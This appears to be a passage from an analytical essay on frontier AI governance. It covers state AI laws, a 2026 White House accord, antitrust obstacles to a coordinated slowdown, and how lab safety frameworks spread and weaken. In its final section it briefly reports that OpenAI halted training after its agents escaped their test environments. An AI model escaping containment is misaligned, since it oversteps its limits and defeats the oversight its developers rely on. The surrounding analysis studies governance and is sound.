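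SB 53 penalises a lab for breaking its own published framework, which also gives the lab a reason to promise less. Zvi Mowshowitz points out on his blog, thezvi, that Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it, alongside its main safety policy. He takes this as evidence that a lab will write one document for the law and another for its real decisions. The state can enforce only the narrower compliance framework. Having two documents is not proof of bad faith, since a lawyer would advise any company to keep its legal promises narrow.

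New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles SB 53 but gives labs only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois also has its own law, SB 315. In September 2026, California added SB 813, which requires a state agency to set criteria for approving independent organisations that can assess AI risks. Developers do not have to hire one, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026).

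China regulates the public launch most closely. Under measures in force since August 2023, companies must pass a security assessment and register before offering many generative AI services to the Chinese public. Regulators have registered hundreds of services and check largely for political and other prohibited content. The measures exempt research and services not offered to the public. Because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots in mainland China, these rules mainly bind their Chinese competitors.

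| Rule | In force | Highest penalty | Decisions it affects | What it leaves to the lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Testing, safeguards and security of models sold in the EU | When to train and when to release |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | $1 million per violation | What the lab publishes and reports | How strict its safeguards are |
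| California SB 813 | Signed September 2026 | None for developers | Which outside evaluators have state approval | Whether to hire one |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | What the lab publishes and how fast it reports incidents | How strict its safeguards are |
| China's generative AI measures | August 2023 | Suspension of the service | Public release in China | Research and internal use |
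| White House Accord | Signed September 2026 | None | Internal checks, outside audits and board oversight | Choice of auditor, safety standards and release |

Regulators have had little time to enforce these rules. The Commission has had its powers for only a few months, SB 53 is in its first year, and New York's law has not taken effect. None of the rules in the table requires a lab to ask permission before training a model or using it in its own research, although competitive pressure is probably strongest on those decisions.

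### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed a one-page agreement with executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. He posted it online as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", but the document itself is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* uses both names for it, and Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* lists the same signatories and provisions for the Joint Commitment.

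The companies promised four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised hacking, and have an internal team check that this monitoring works. An independent auditor or evaluator will also check the monitoring, and an independent board committee will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

Under the third layer, the outsider assesses whether the company's controls are "operating as intended", so a lab could pass with controls that are intended to do very little. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. The Accord also has no penalty for a company that ignores it. Two weeks before the signing, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology said in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) that outside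 testers can find faults but cannot change a company's behaviour by themselves. She wanted common measurement standards, a way to tell outsiders about failed checks, and an obligation to fix what the testers find.

The signatories disagree with the White House about where the Accord leads. The text allows that its steps might one day become law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the Accord only "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks declared that the companies were accepting responsibility for AI safety. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation. The Accord could still acquire some legal force by accident, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can charge a company with deceiving the public, as it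 charged Google in 2011. A lab that advertised an audit it never held might face the same charge.

### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. They will need lawyers at these meetings because the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains why a joint slowdown could violate it.

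Suppose the lab in the earlier example and its closest rival each want two more months of testing and would wait if the other did. If they agree to wait, customers go two months without either improved product. A court could see this as a restriction of output, like an agreement between two oil companies to pump less. Courts condemn a "naked" output restriction, one with no purpose except to limit production, without asking whether it did any good. They judge other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

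Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust cases. In a 1978 case that Holland & Knight cites, a society of professional engineers had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because it implied that competition itself was unreasonable. A lab that claims competition makes AI dangerous is making much the same argument.

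John Bergmayer, legal director of the campaign group Public Knowledge, thinks the labs trapped themselves by talking about a slowdown. They could have stressed joint work on safety protocols, with later releases as a side effect, he says in Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence*. But David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, believes that agreements to prevent a catastrophe eventually increase output, and that the law protects restrictions that support a legitimate joint project.

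Antitrust law can also protect safety. The European Commission once fined carmakers about $1 billion because they had worked together on cleaner exhausts and then agreed not to do better than the law required. Labs could face similar penalties if they met to set a safety standard and agreed not to exceed it. A blanket antitrust exemption would make it easier for labs to cooperate on safety, but it would also remove this protection.

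American officials do not think the labs need an antitrust exemption to cooperate on safety. A 2014 policy statement allows competitors to share technical warnings about cyberattacks, and Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* predicts similar treatment for model vulnerabilities, incident reports and joint tests. It describes the treatment of talks on release dates or the pace of development as less certain. US agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to AI Central. Even if the Justice Department approved an agreement, customers or smaller rivals could still sue.

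The proposals for an exemption differ a good deal in size:

- Amodei asked in September for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes him.
- Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed to protect the sharing of information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. Someone familiar with the matter said that their bill had become part of the annual defence bill, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*.
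- By October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, reports Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

Only the last of these would clearly let the two labs in the example agree on a date. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company needed no waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but those talks seem to have been about safety cooperation rather than a joint slowdown.

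A law would avoid the problem. If Congress imposed a waiting period, each lab could comply without agreeing on anything with its rivals. American courts also generally let competitors lobby together for a law, even one that imposes a restriction they could not lawfully agree on in private. Labs therefore have a good legal reason to go to Congress, whether they want a joint slowdown or a cartel.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI propose

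Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, suggests five principles for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's* summarises what they would require:

1. Labs would assess the risks of an advanced model before they train it or use it internally.
2. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block those it considers unsafe.
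3. Labs would admit embedded evaluators with access like an employee's.
4. A lab might have to wait 60 to 90 days before it used a powerful new model to develop the next one. This is the proposed speed limit on recursive self-improvement.
5. Labs would have to meet safety thresholds before they advanced their models further.

The first and fourth principles apply to decisions that current laws mostly don't cover. Anthropic has begun to apply a weak version of the speed limit to itself by waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier", according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei also wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and he says a company that obeys it should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness.

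OpenAI's leaders renewed their own call for tighter rules on the same day (Grande, 2026). They had set out the programme in September. OpenAI, which had long resisted regulation, asked Congress for common tests, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and compulsory reports of serious incidents. It wanted the rules to depend on what a model can do rather than the company's size (NDTV, *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*). It also asked for evaluations that a model must pass before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). OpenAI also backed the FRONTIER Act, a House proposal that would make embedded evaluators compulsory.

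Altman said that labs should begin without waiting for a law or an antitrust exemption, and that "pacing" does not mean stopping (NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Backs Federal AI Safety Framework As Capabilities Race Ahead*). Amodei likewise calls a pause infeasible and undesirable.

Some critics think this is far too little. Andrew Yoon, of the nonprofit CivAI, argued that Amodei's waiting periods would still let AI progress speed up dramatically. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill that would ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced development until federal rules are in place. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, doubt that anyone can reliably judge how dangerous a future model will be. They fear that labs would carry on as before, but with official approval.

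### Regulatory capture, or a cost that no lab can bear alone?

Other critics suspect that the labs want rules to keep rivals out, a form of regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the firms it is meant to restrain. Clubic reports that Sacks accused Anthropic and OpenAI of being a duopoly that used safety as a pretext for a cartel. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that a company asking for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time sets off "all of my alarm bells". Aidan Gomez, whose Canadian company Cohere competes with the large labs, objected to a few commercially aligned firms writing the rules. China's Global Times wrote of "regulatory monopolies" designed to hold China back.

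The labs have a narrow lead to protect. A Mozilla report in September estimated that open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. Customers can run open-weight models more cheaply on their own machines, and many of the best come from China. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that the timing of the calls for pacing was "very suspicious". Max von Thun, of the Open Markets Institute, warned against letting companies form "a safety cartel". Both still believe that much of the labs' concern about safety is real.

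The labs reply that a company that slows down alone loses customers, staff and influence to less careful rivals. The race model described earlier supports this under some conditions, since a safety minimum in that model could backfire if it bound only the leader. So even a lab with no interest in a cartel would ask for a rule that binds its competitors. Fligstein's theory suggests that labs may have both motives, because managers who want a stable market can gain from safer models and from fewer challengers.

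The details of a rule are better evidence of regulatory capture than the speeches made for it. Capture is more plausible if the rule applies to small companies that pose little danger. OpenAI says that its proposals should cover only the handful of firms with the most powerful models and should not restrict open ones, which counts against the accusation of capture. But a rule based on capability, unlike one based on company size, will reach a cheaper challenger once its models are good enough. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) recommends regulating large developers as companies, partly because technical thresholds for models soon go out of date. This approach protects small firms better but could miss one that trains a dangerous model.

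Fixed costs matter for the same reason. Suppose audits and paperwork cost every covered lab $20 million a year. A lab with $60 billion in revenue would spend 0.03% of it, while a challenger with $200 million would spend 10%. An established lab that proposed these requirements without an exemption for small firms would gain protection from competitors at little cost to itself. SB 53's revenue threshold spares the challenger most of the cost.

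A company gives the best evidence that it is sincere about a proposed rule when the rule would burden it more than its rivals. If Amodei's 90-day wait applied only to models that advance the frontier, leading labs would have to wait while followers did not. Mozilla estimates that the gap between them is little more than four months, so the leaders would risk losing much of their advantage, though they could still sell the new model and do other research during the wait. If the wait applied to every model above a fixed level of capability, followers would also have to wait when they reached that level, and the leaders would keep more of their advantage. Two bills with the same 90-day wait could therefore have opposite effects on competition, depending on which models they covered.

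The four California bills that OpenAI supported would burden it less. SB 813 does not require labs to hire anyone, another bill mainly regulates auditors, and a third applies to companies that make or supply synthetic DNA. Only the fourth, which requires child-safety audits for companion chatbots, might impose much on a company like OpenAI. Its support is still a change, because it had previously lobbied against some of these bills.

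It also matters whether a rule shields the companies that obey it. A firm seeking protection would want federal law to replace stricter state laws and limit lawsuits. Amodei opposes both in his essay. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had already said that Congress should override state safety laws only with a federal law at least as strong as the company's own proposals. These positions are burdensome for a company that faces regulators in several states.

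Anthropic's lobbying on federal bills does not match them. According to Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI, the only federal bill the company has supported was an industry draft in October. The draft would have overridden certain state AI laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when catastrophic harm was imminent. Bullock says that Anthropic apparently now considers the draft a mistake, which he does not believe. The company has, however, supported several state laws, and its chief executive has now put stricter demands in writing.

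Bullock suggests drafting the strong federal bill that Amodei describes and asking Anthropic to support or oppose it publicly. The bill would need to include the government's power to block models, the waiting period and full liability, because a lab interested mainly in protection would try to remove those first. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) adds two useful conditions for any such law: it should not systematically disadvantage careful labs or concentrate power in a few companies. An amendment exempting small developers from the paperwork would show whether the large labs still supported the bill when it gave them no advantage over challengers.

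## Where do safety norms come from, and when do they bind?

Current laws leave labs largely free to decide when to train a model and how to use it in their own research. Apart from the judgement of a lab's leaders, the main restraint on these decisions is norms, which are shared expectations about how a responsible lab behaves, backed by the approval or disapproval of people whose opinion matters to the lab. The best publicly documented norm is that a lab should publish a frontier safety framework. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and eleven other companies had followed by late 2025. Most of them adopted the outline but left out the parts that would limit their own choices.

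### Three ways organisations grow alike

DiMaggio and Powell (1983), in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, wanted to know why organisations in the same field become so similar. Market competition was the traditional answer, but they thought that states and professions had become more important. They described three processes:

- coercive isomorphism, in which an organisation changes because a government, or another organisation it depends on, puts pressure on it;
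- mimetic isomorphism, in which managers who are unsure what to do copy an organisation that seems successful;
- normative isomorphism, in which people with the same training and professional contacts take the same ideas of good practice to every employer.

"The Iron Cage Revisited" (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983) predicts that organisations grow alike faster when they get their resources from the same few sources, when their goals and technology are uncertain, and when their staff belong to a strong profession. Frontier labs fit this description well. They buy chips and cloud services from a handful of companies, nobody is sure how to make their models safe, and their safety researchers tend to know one another.

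Isomorphism is the result of these processes, so it cannot explain why a practice spread. Boxenbaum points out in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* that many researchers have mistakenly treated it as the cause. To explain why twelve companies have safety frameworks, we have to find out who influenced whom, and the frameworks' dates help.

### How the frameworks spread

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, defined levels of dangerous capability, listed the safeguards each level would require, and said the company would pause if it could not provide them. Anthropic credited much of the idea to ARC Evals, a nonprofit that tests models and is now called METR. OpenAI published a similar document three months later, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024.

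No government had ordered these companies to write a framework, so frameworks seem to have spread at first through imitation, professional influence or both. The two are hard to separate. OpenAI might have copied Anthropic, but safety researchers at the labs read the same papers and had often worked together, so both companies might have got the idea from the same people.

Governments became involved at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, where sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris the following February. Others signed later. The deadline seems to have had some effect, since Meta published its framework a week before the Paris summit and xAI published a draft that month. Government pressure might also have influenced Google DeepMind's framework, which came out four days before the Seoul summit.

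But the pressure was mild. Six signatories, including Mistral AI in France and Zhipu AI in China, had still published no framework when *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the field. Five of the six are headquartered outside the United States and Britain, at some distance from the researchers who developed the idea. But so are Naver in South Korea and G42 in Abu Dhabi, which did publish frameworks. G42 is a clear example of the normative route, because it had help from SaferAI, the French nonprofit where Stelling and colleagues did their study.

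California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act have since made the norm partly compulsory. A company can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. Labs that revise their frameworks now may be doing so only to obey the law, so newer documents are weaker evidence of what their staff or rivals expect.

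### What the companies actually promised

A company can publish a framework without changing much else. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that many organisations adopt formal structures because society regards them as the proper way to do things. Conforming brings legitimacy and resources and helps an organisation survive. If the structure gets in the way of the work, managers can resort to decoupling, which means keeping the structure for appearances while the work goes on as before.

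To detect decoupling, we need to compare what a company promises with what it does. Stelling and colleagues examined the promises by scoring twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them (with security and safeguards, for example) and governance.

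A company scored 0% on a criterion that its framework did not mention, 50% for moderate coverage with important gaps, and 100% for meeting the highest possible standard. Wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than wording such as "we will". Two researchers divided the initial scoring between them, and two others checked the results for consistency.

| Company | Governance | Treating risks | Analysing risks | Identifying risks | Overall |
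|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
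| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% | 18% |
| Best of all twelve combined | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% | 54% |

A company that copied the best provision on each criterion from any of the twelve companies would score 54%, three times the median. The companies have therefore copied one another's outlines much more than one another's strictest clauses. Nine of the twelve monitor two to four kinds of danger, mostly from the same short list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Most do not explain why they left out other dangers, and nine scored zero on searching for kinds of risk that nobody has identified yet. This looks like imitation under uncertainty, since a company that had worked out its own list could probably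 explain its choices.

Stelling and colleagues suggest two explanations for the low scores. One is that nobody yet knows how to measure these risks well, which may be why even the companies' best risk analysis provisions combined score only 39%. The other is that companies haven't adopted practices that already exist. In governance, the best provisions combined score 75%, but the median score is 20%. Banks have long had risk officers, internal auditors and board risk committees, which AI companies could copy. Yet eight of the twelve companies scored zero on having an executive risk officer, and seven scored zero on internal audit. All twelve scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports.

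These missing provisions would give someone the standing to object to a release, or at least to tell others about a problem. The governance scores are consistent with Meyer and Rowan's expectation that organisations that conform for appearances avoid close inspection. The scores could also have a more innocent explanation, that young companies grew quickly and wrote their technical rules first. That explanation fits Google, Meta and Microsoft less well, because they are older and have had auditors for decades.

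The scores are only a rough guide. The benchmark is deliberately ambitious, and the researchers gave credit for having a process even if it might be a poor one, so a lab could set its danger threshold too high to catch anything and still score well for having one. SaferAI also had an interest in G42's framework, which came third.

Rankings change with the method too. Meta scored one point above Google DeepMind in this study, while AI Lab Watch, which looked at a wider range of safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The study used the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, from before the company withdrew its promise to pause unilaterally.

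### When conduct departs from the promise

A low score is not evidence of decoupling, because a lab that promises little can easily keep its promises. If executives "may" delay a release "as appropriate" under a framework, no release can violate it. Stelling and colleagues found such wording in most of the passages on pausing development. Vagueness can therefore substitute for decoupling, because it lets a company gain the legitimacy of having a framework without being caught breaking it.

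When AI companies make clearer promises, outsiders can more easily see where they fall short. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which a lab describes a model's abilities and test results, although its framework had said it would share such results. The February draft of the framework had also included specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and the final framework, published in August, no longer contained them. Because the thresholds were only in a draft, xAI had not formally broken a commitment, but outsiders lost a standard for judging its next model.

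OpenAI promised a fifth of its compute to its superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems more capable than people. By 2024, according to Interconnects, the company could no longer keep this promise because it needed more and more capital and faced competition. Jan Leike, who had helped lead the team, said when he left that it had sometimes struggled to get compute. If he hadn't resigned, the public might not have known about the problem.

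### The people who carry the norms

Professional norms depend on people who believe in them and take them from job to job. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes the people who do this in AI as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Its ideas come largely from effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), longtermism (which gives great moral weight to the far future) and research on threats to humanity's survival.

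Ahmed and colleagues studied four ways the community forms and maintains itself: through web forums and career advice, AI forecasts, research papers, and prize competitions. In the typical path they sketch, a computer science student worried about the ethics of AI joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence* and follows online debates about how to do the most good. She then takes a job building language models and reads papers from the same forums in her spare time. By then, the community has influenced her education, her choice of career and her idea of what makes a model dangerous.

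Money has also held the community together. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried funded many of its organisations and projects through the FTX Future Fund. The fund dissolved when his exchange went bankrupt, but the community survived. Its members now work in companies, universities and policy organisations. Ahmed and colleagues studied how the community sustains itself, so their work is better evidence of shared beliefs than of influence on any particular release.

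A close community can make norms stronger, because a researcher who cuts corners may lose the respect of friends at several labs. It can also give everyone the same blind spots. The short list of dangers in most frameworks matches what this community worries about. Researchers in AI ethics, who often see themselves as this community's opponents, put more weight on harms that AI systems already cause.

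Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that people worried about existential risk avoided academia's problems by building their own intellectual community, but may have lost some of academia's strengths. Independent checking could be one of them. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten papers on alignment, the problem of keeping an AI system's behaviour compatible with human values. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim.

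The sample is only ten papers, all coded by one person, although Navaie calculates that the true share with such a check is unlikely to exceed about 28%. Nine of the ten did discuss their own limitations. If the pattern holds in a larger sample, alignment researchers usually acknowledge the limitations of their work but seldom test one another's results.

### Leaving, and threatening to leave

Very few people know how to train or test a frontier model, and rival labs want to hire them. When they leave, their lab loses time and knowledge, and a competitor may gain that knowledge. This gives staff influence that outside critics lack. Staff do not always use it to push for caution. In 2023, for example, OpenAI's employees got Sam Altman reinstated by threatening to resign.

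Leike was one of several researchers who left publicly over safety. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024, after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it tried to build AI as capable as people. William Saunders, another former employee, gave written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee that September. People who leave this way give something up, which makes their complaints more credible than an anonymous remark. They can still be wrong, and they may know only part of what the company was doing.

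A resignation also removes a cautious voice from the lab. Interconnects argues that making ChatGPT or another widely used system somewhat safer does more good than building a perfectly safe one that nobody uses. On that view, a worried researcher should often stay, even if it means accepting a smaller role. If many worried researchers leave, those who remain may come to see working with fewer precautions as normal.

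Open letters let people object without giving up their jobs. "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from July 2026, had more than 1,100 signatories at launch. Amodei used almost the same words in his appeal two months later, but this does not prove that the letter persuaded him. A signature is a weaker sign of conviction than a resignation because the signer gives up less. But a public list of names can show a worried employee that others agree, which makes it easier to raise the same concern at work.

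In November 2026, news outlets reported that some staff at both OpenAI and Anthropic doubted their companies could release their strongest models safely. Such doubts restrain a lab only if they reach someone with the power to delay a release, or if enough staff would leave or speak out when managers ignored their concerns.

### The Race to the Top

Amodei believes that competition for staff can raise safety standards across the industry, a process he calls the "Race to the Top". In his November essay, he describes how Anthropic adopts a responsible practice and becomes known for it. Some candidates choose Anthropic for that reason, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done this, he writes, the other companies "become much more interested" in the practice. He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and compares the process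 to Adam Smith's invisible hand.

The idea is plausible because a lab that keeps losing good researchers over a missing practice has a commercial reason to adopt it, even if the lab doesn't care about safety. But the evidence is Amodei's own account, and he runs the company that benefits from the story. He refers to the practice only as "X" and names no rival that adopted it. Rivals may also be interested in a practice without following it.

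Zvi Mowshowitz also objects on thezvi that candidates for jobs at Anthropic need to fit its culture, so they may praise a practice because the company likes to hear it. If they repeat that praise to a rival, the rival will overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits. Mowshowitz thinks the effects are usually good anyway. They may be at first, but a rival that adopts a burdensome practice and still loses candidates has a reason to drop it.

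Amodei's request also biases what rivals hear, because he has asked recruits to mention safety, while nobody asks those who came for the salary to say so. Someone independent could check the claim by surveying candidates anonymously and comparing when rivals changed their policies with when they lost recruits.

Frontier safety frameworks are probably the best example in favour of the strategy. Anthropic published first, others followed, and its framework still had the highest score in the study. But the median score of 18% indicates that the followers mostly copied the outline. Candidates see only what a company makes public, so a rival can satisfy many of them with an announcement.

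Amodei concedes that although a leading company has more influence over its rivals, staying ahead also speeds up the whole field. He adds that the strategy still works, less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. Mowshowitz argues that if Anthropic can improve its rivals' behaviour from second place, the strategy is a weaker reason for trying to stay first. He also considers Anthropic's safety standard far too low. If he is right, a race towards that standard would not be worthwhile even if every company met it.

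### How norms erode

Norms can weaken without anyone deciding to abandon them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called one such process the normalization of deviance in her 1996 book on the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*. People break a safety rule slightly, nothing bad happens, and after enough repetitions they start to see the breach as normal.

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, summarise the *Challenger* disaster. For years, engineers had openly recorded that hot gas was eroding the O-rings, the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Each flight that returned safely seemed to confirm that the erosion was acceptable. On the night of 27 January 1986, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol argued against launching the next morning because of the cold. They were under pressure because the launch had already been delayed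 several times, and by then people who wanted to wait had to prove that launching was unsafe. Their objections failed, and *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts.

The shuttle's 24 earlier safe flights were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. If each flight had a 4% chance of disaster, 24 safe flights in a row would still happen more than a third of the time.

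Vaughan argued that the managers sincerely believed the launch was safe and had not knowingly gambled with the astronauts' lives. In her account, unlike in the race model, competition can lower safety without anyone calculating how much safety to give up.

Normalization also differs from decoupling, in which the rule stays the same and practice departs from it. In normalization, people's idea of what the rule requires changes too. Suppose the lab in the earlier example normally tests a model for eight weeks. It releases one after six because a rival is close, and no harm follows. The next schedule allows six weeks, which people now take to be what the rule requires, so a tester who wants eight has to justify the extra two.

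Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms behind this kind of drift:

1. Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle.
2. People take the absence of a disaster as proof of safety.
3. Information about risks gets stuck between departments or levels of management, which Vaughan called structural secrecy.
4. Outside overseers lose their independence.

They illustrate the last two with two more disasters. Before the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators had worked around small faults informally, so warnings did not reach people who could have acted on them. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, Boeing employees did much of the safety certification on behalf of the aviation regulator.

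Some parallels with AI are strong. Labs face heavy commercial pressure, and they mostly write, run and enforce their own safety tests, much as Boeing did. The evidence for structural secrecy at the labs is weaker, because it comes largely from complaints by researchers who left, and those who stayed might describe the same company differently.

Barkett and colleagues write that the conditions for normalization are present in AI, but that "consistency is not proof", since the same facts would fit companies that are learning under difficult conditions. Their three cases all ended in disaster, so we cannot infer from them how often such conditions lead to one. Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies that found similar dynamics in healthcare, rail, aviation, nuclear power, and oil and gas.

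AI labs may be better placed than these industries to prevent such failures. They employ many people whose job is to worry about them, and they discuss the dangers more openly than NASA or Boeing did. But it is harder to tell whether a strange response from a model is a warning than it is to inspect a worn seal.

Barkett and colleagues propose a test that can be run before a disaster happens. If labs are learning, changes to their safety frameworks should follow new information about safety. If they are normalizing deviance, the changes should follow competitive events and loosen the rules.

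The revisions that Stelling and colleagues tracked in 2025 allow a first, limited use of this test. xAI dropped its thresholds and changed many instances of "would" to "may" a month after releasing Grok 4, which fits normalization better than learning. Google DeepMind's record is more mixed. In September it replaced a precise threshold for AI research, double the 2020–2024 pace of progress, with "substantially accelerating from historical rates". But the same version also began to cover harmful manipulation, which most companies ignore. Neither company explained the looser wording, so outsiders cannot tell whether it came from experience or from pressure. Two companies are far too few to settle the matter.

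Some frameworks let one lab's lower standards spread to others. Google DeepMind's 2025 version allows it to consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models. Meta's strictest threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible. Under its policy at the time, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if rivals lacked equivalent ones, though it would also press the US government to act. If one lab cuts its precautions under such rules, the others may cut theirs without violating their own frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counters that fixed thresholds could put a careful lab at a disadvantage, as a minimum standard that binds only one lab can in the race model.

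### When norms have held

In May 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign strict non-disparagement agreements or risk losing equity they had already earned. Altman apologised, and within about a week the company had released most former employees from the agreements. The reporters had the documents, so OpenAI could hardly deny the practice. The practice also affected every researcher who might one day leave, at a time when the company needed to keep the ones it had. Staff were defending their own money and freedom to speak, and OpenAI gave up little by reversing course. Few safety norms have such favourable conditions.

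The missing Grok 4 model card was just as easy to spot. xAI published one in August 2025, about six weeks after the release. Critics may have helped prompt this, but customers were already using the model. xAI had little reason to fear losing staff over the delay. A visible breach may be enough to get a document published late, but stopping a release would take stronger pressure.

OpenAI's compute promise was much harder to enforce, because outsiders could not see how the company divided its chips. By the time a senior researcher complained in public, the team had already been short of compute. Departures can expose a broken promise this way, but a norm that depends on them will usually work too late. Staff can report problems earlier if they are safe from retaliation. In the framework study, only Anthropic, G42, Microsoft and xAI scored 75% or more for protecting employees who speak up.

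Outside inspectors could find such problems without anyone having to resign, provided they can see enough. Anthropic's 2025 policy promised a third-party review about once a year of whether the company had followed its procedures, but not of whether its safeguards worked. Embedded evaluators are meant to see much more, but according to thezvi, labs have not given them the full employee-like access that was promised, partly because the labs want to protect their intellectual property. These restrictions matter most for training and internal use, where customers can't notice a broken promise and an evaluator may be the only outsider who could.

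## How did the three forces combine in actual decisions?

In the autumn of 2026, two labs announced that they had interrupted or postponed training, a decision outsiders seldom hear about. OpenAI stopped training after its agents escaped their test environments. Anthropic postponed its next model although it reported no incident. Google, which had been losing ground to both, gave its new flagship to a few vetted users first and sold it widely about two weeks later. Competition explains fairly well why these interruptions were short, but less well why they happened or why each lab chose a different kind.

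### What Anthropic promised about pausing

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, required the company to pause whenever it lacked the safeguards a model needed, whatever its rivals were doing. By 2025 the policy let the company lower its safeguards if rivals lacked equivalent ones. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped the original pledge to pause. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

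Suppose the lab in the earlier example finds that its new model is too dangerous for its filters to handle, and that its closest rival is six weeks behind. The 2023 wording would require a pause. Under version 3.0, the lab would also ask whether six weeks is a significant lead, and could reasonably decide that it isn't. The newer rule therefore requires the least of the company when competitors are closest, which is also when the race model predicts the fewest precautions. It will also be harder for outsiders to enforce, because nobody can measure a lab's lead with much confidence.

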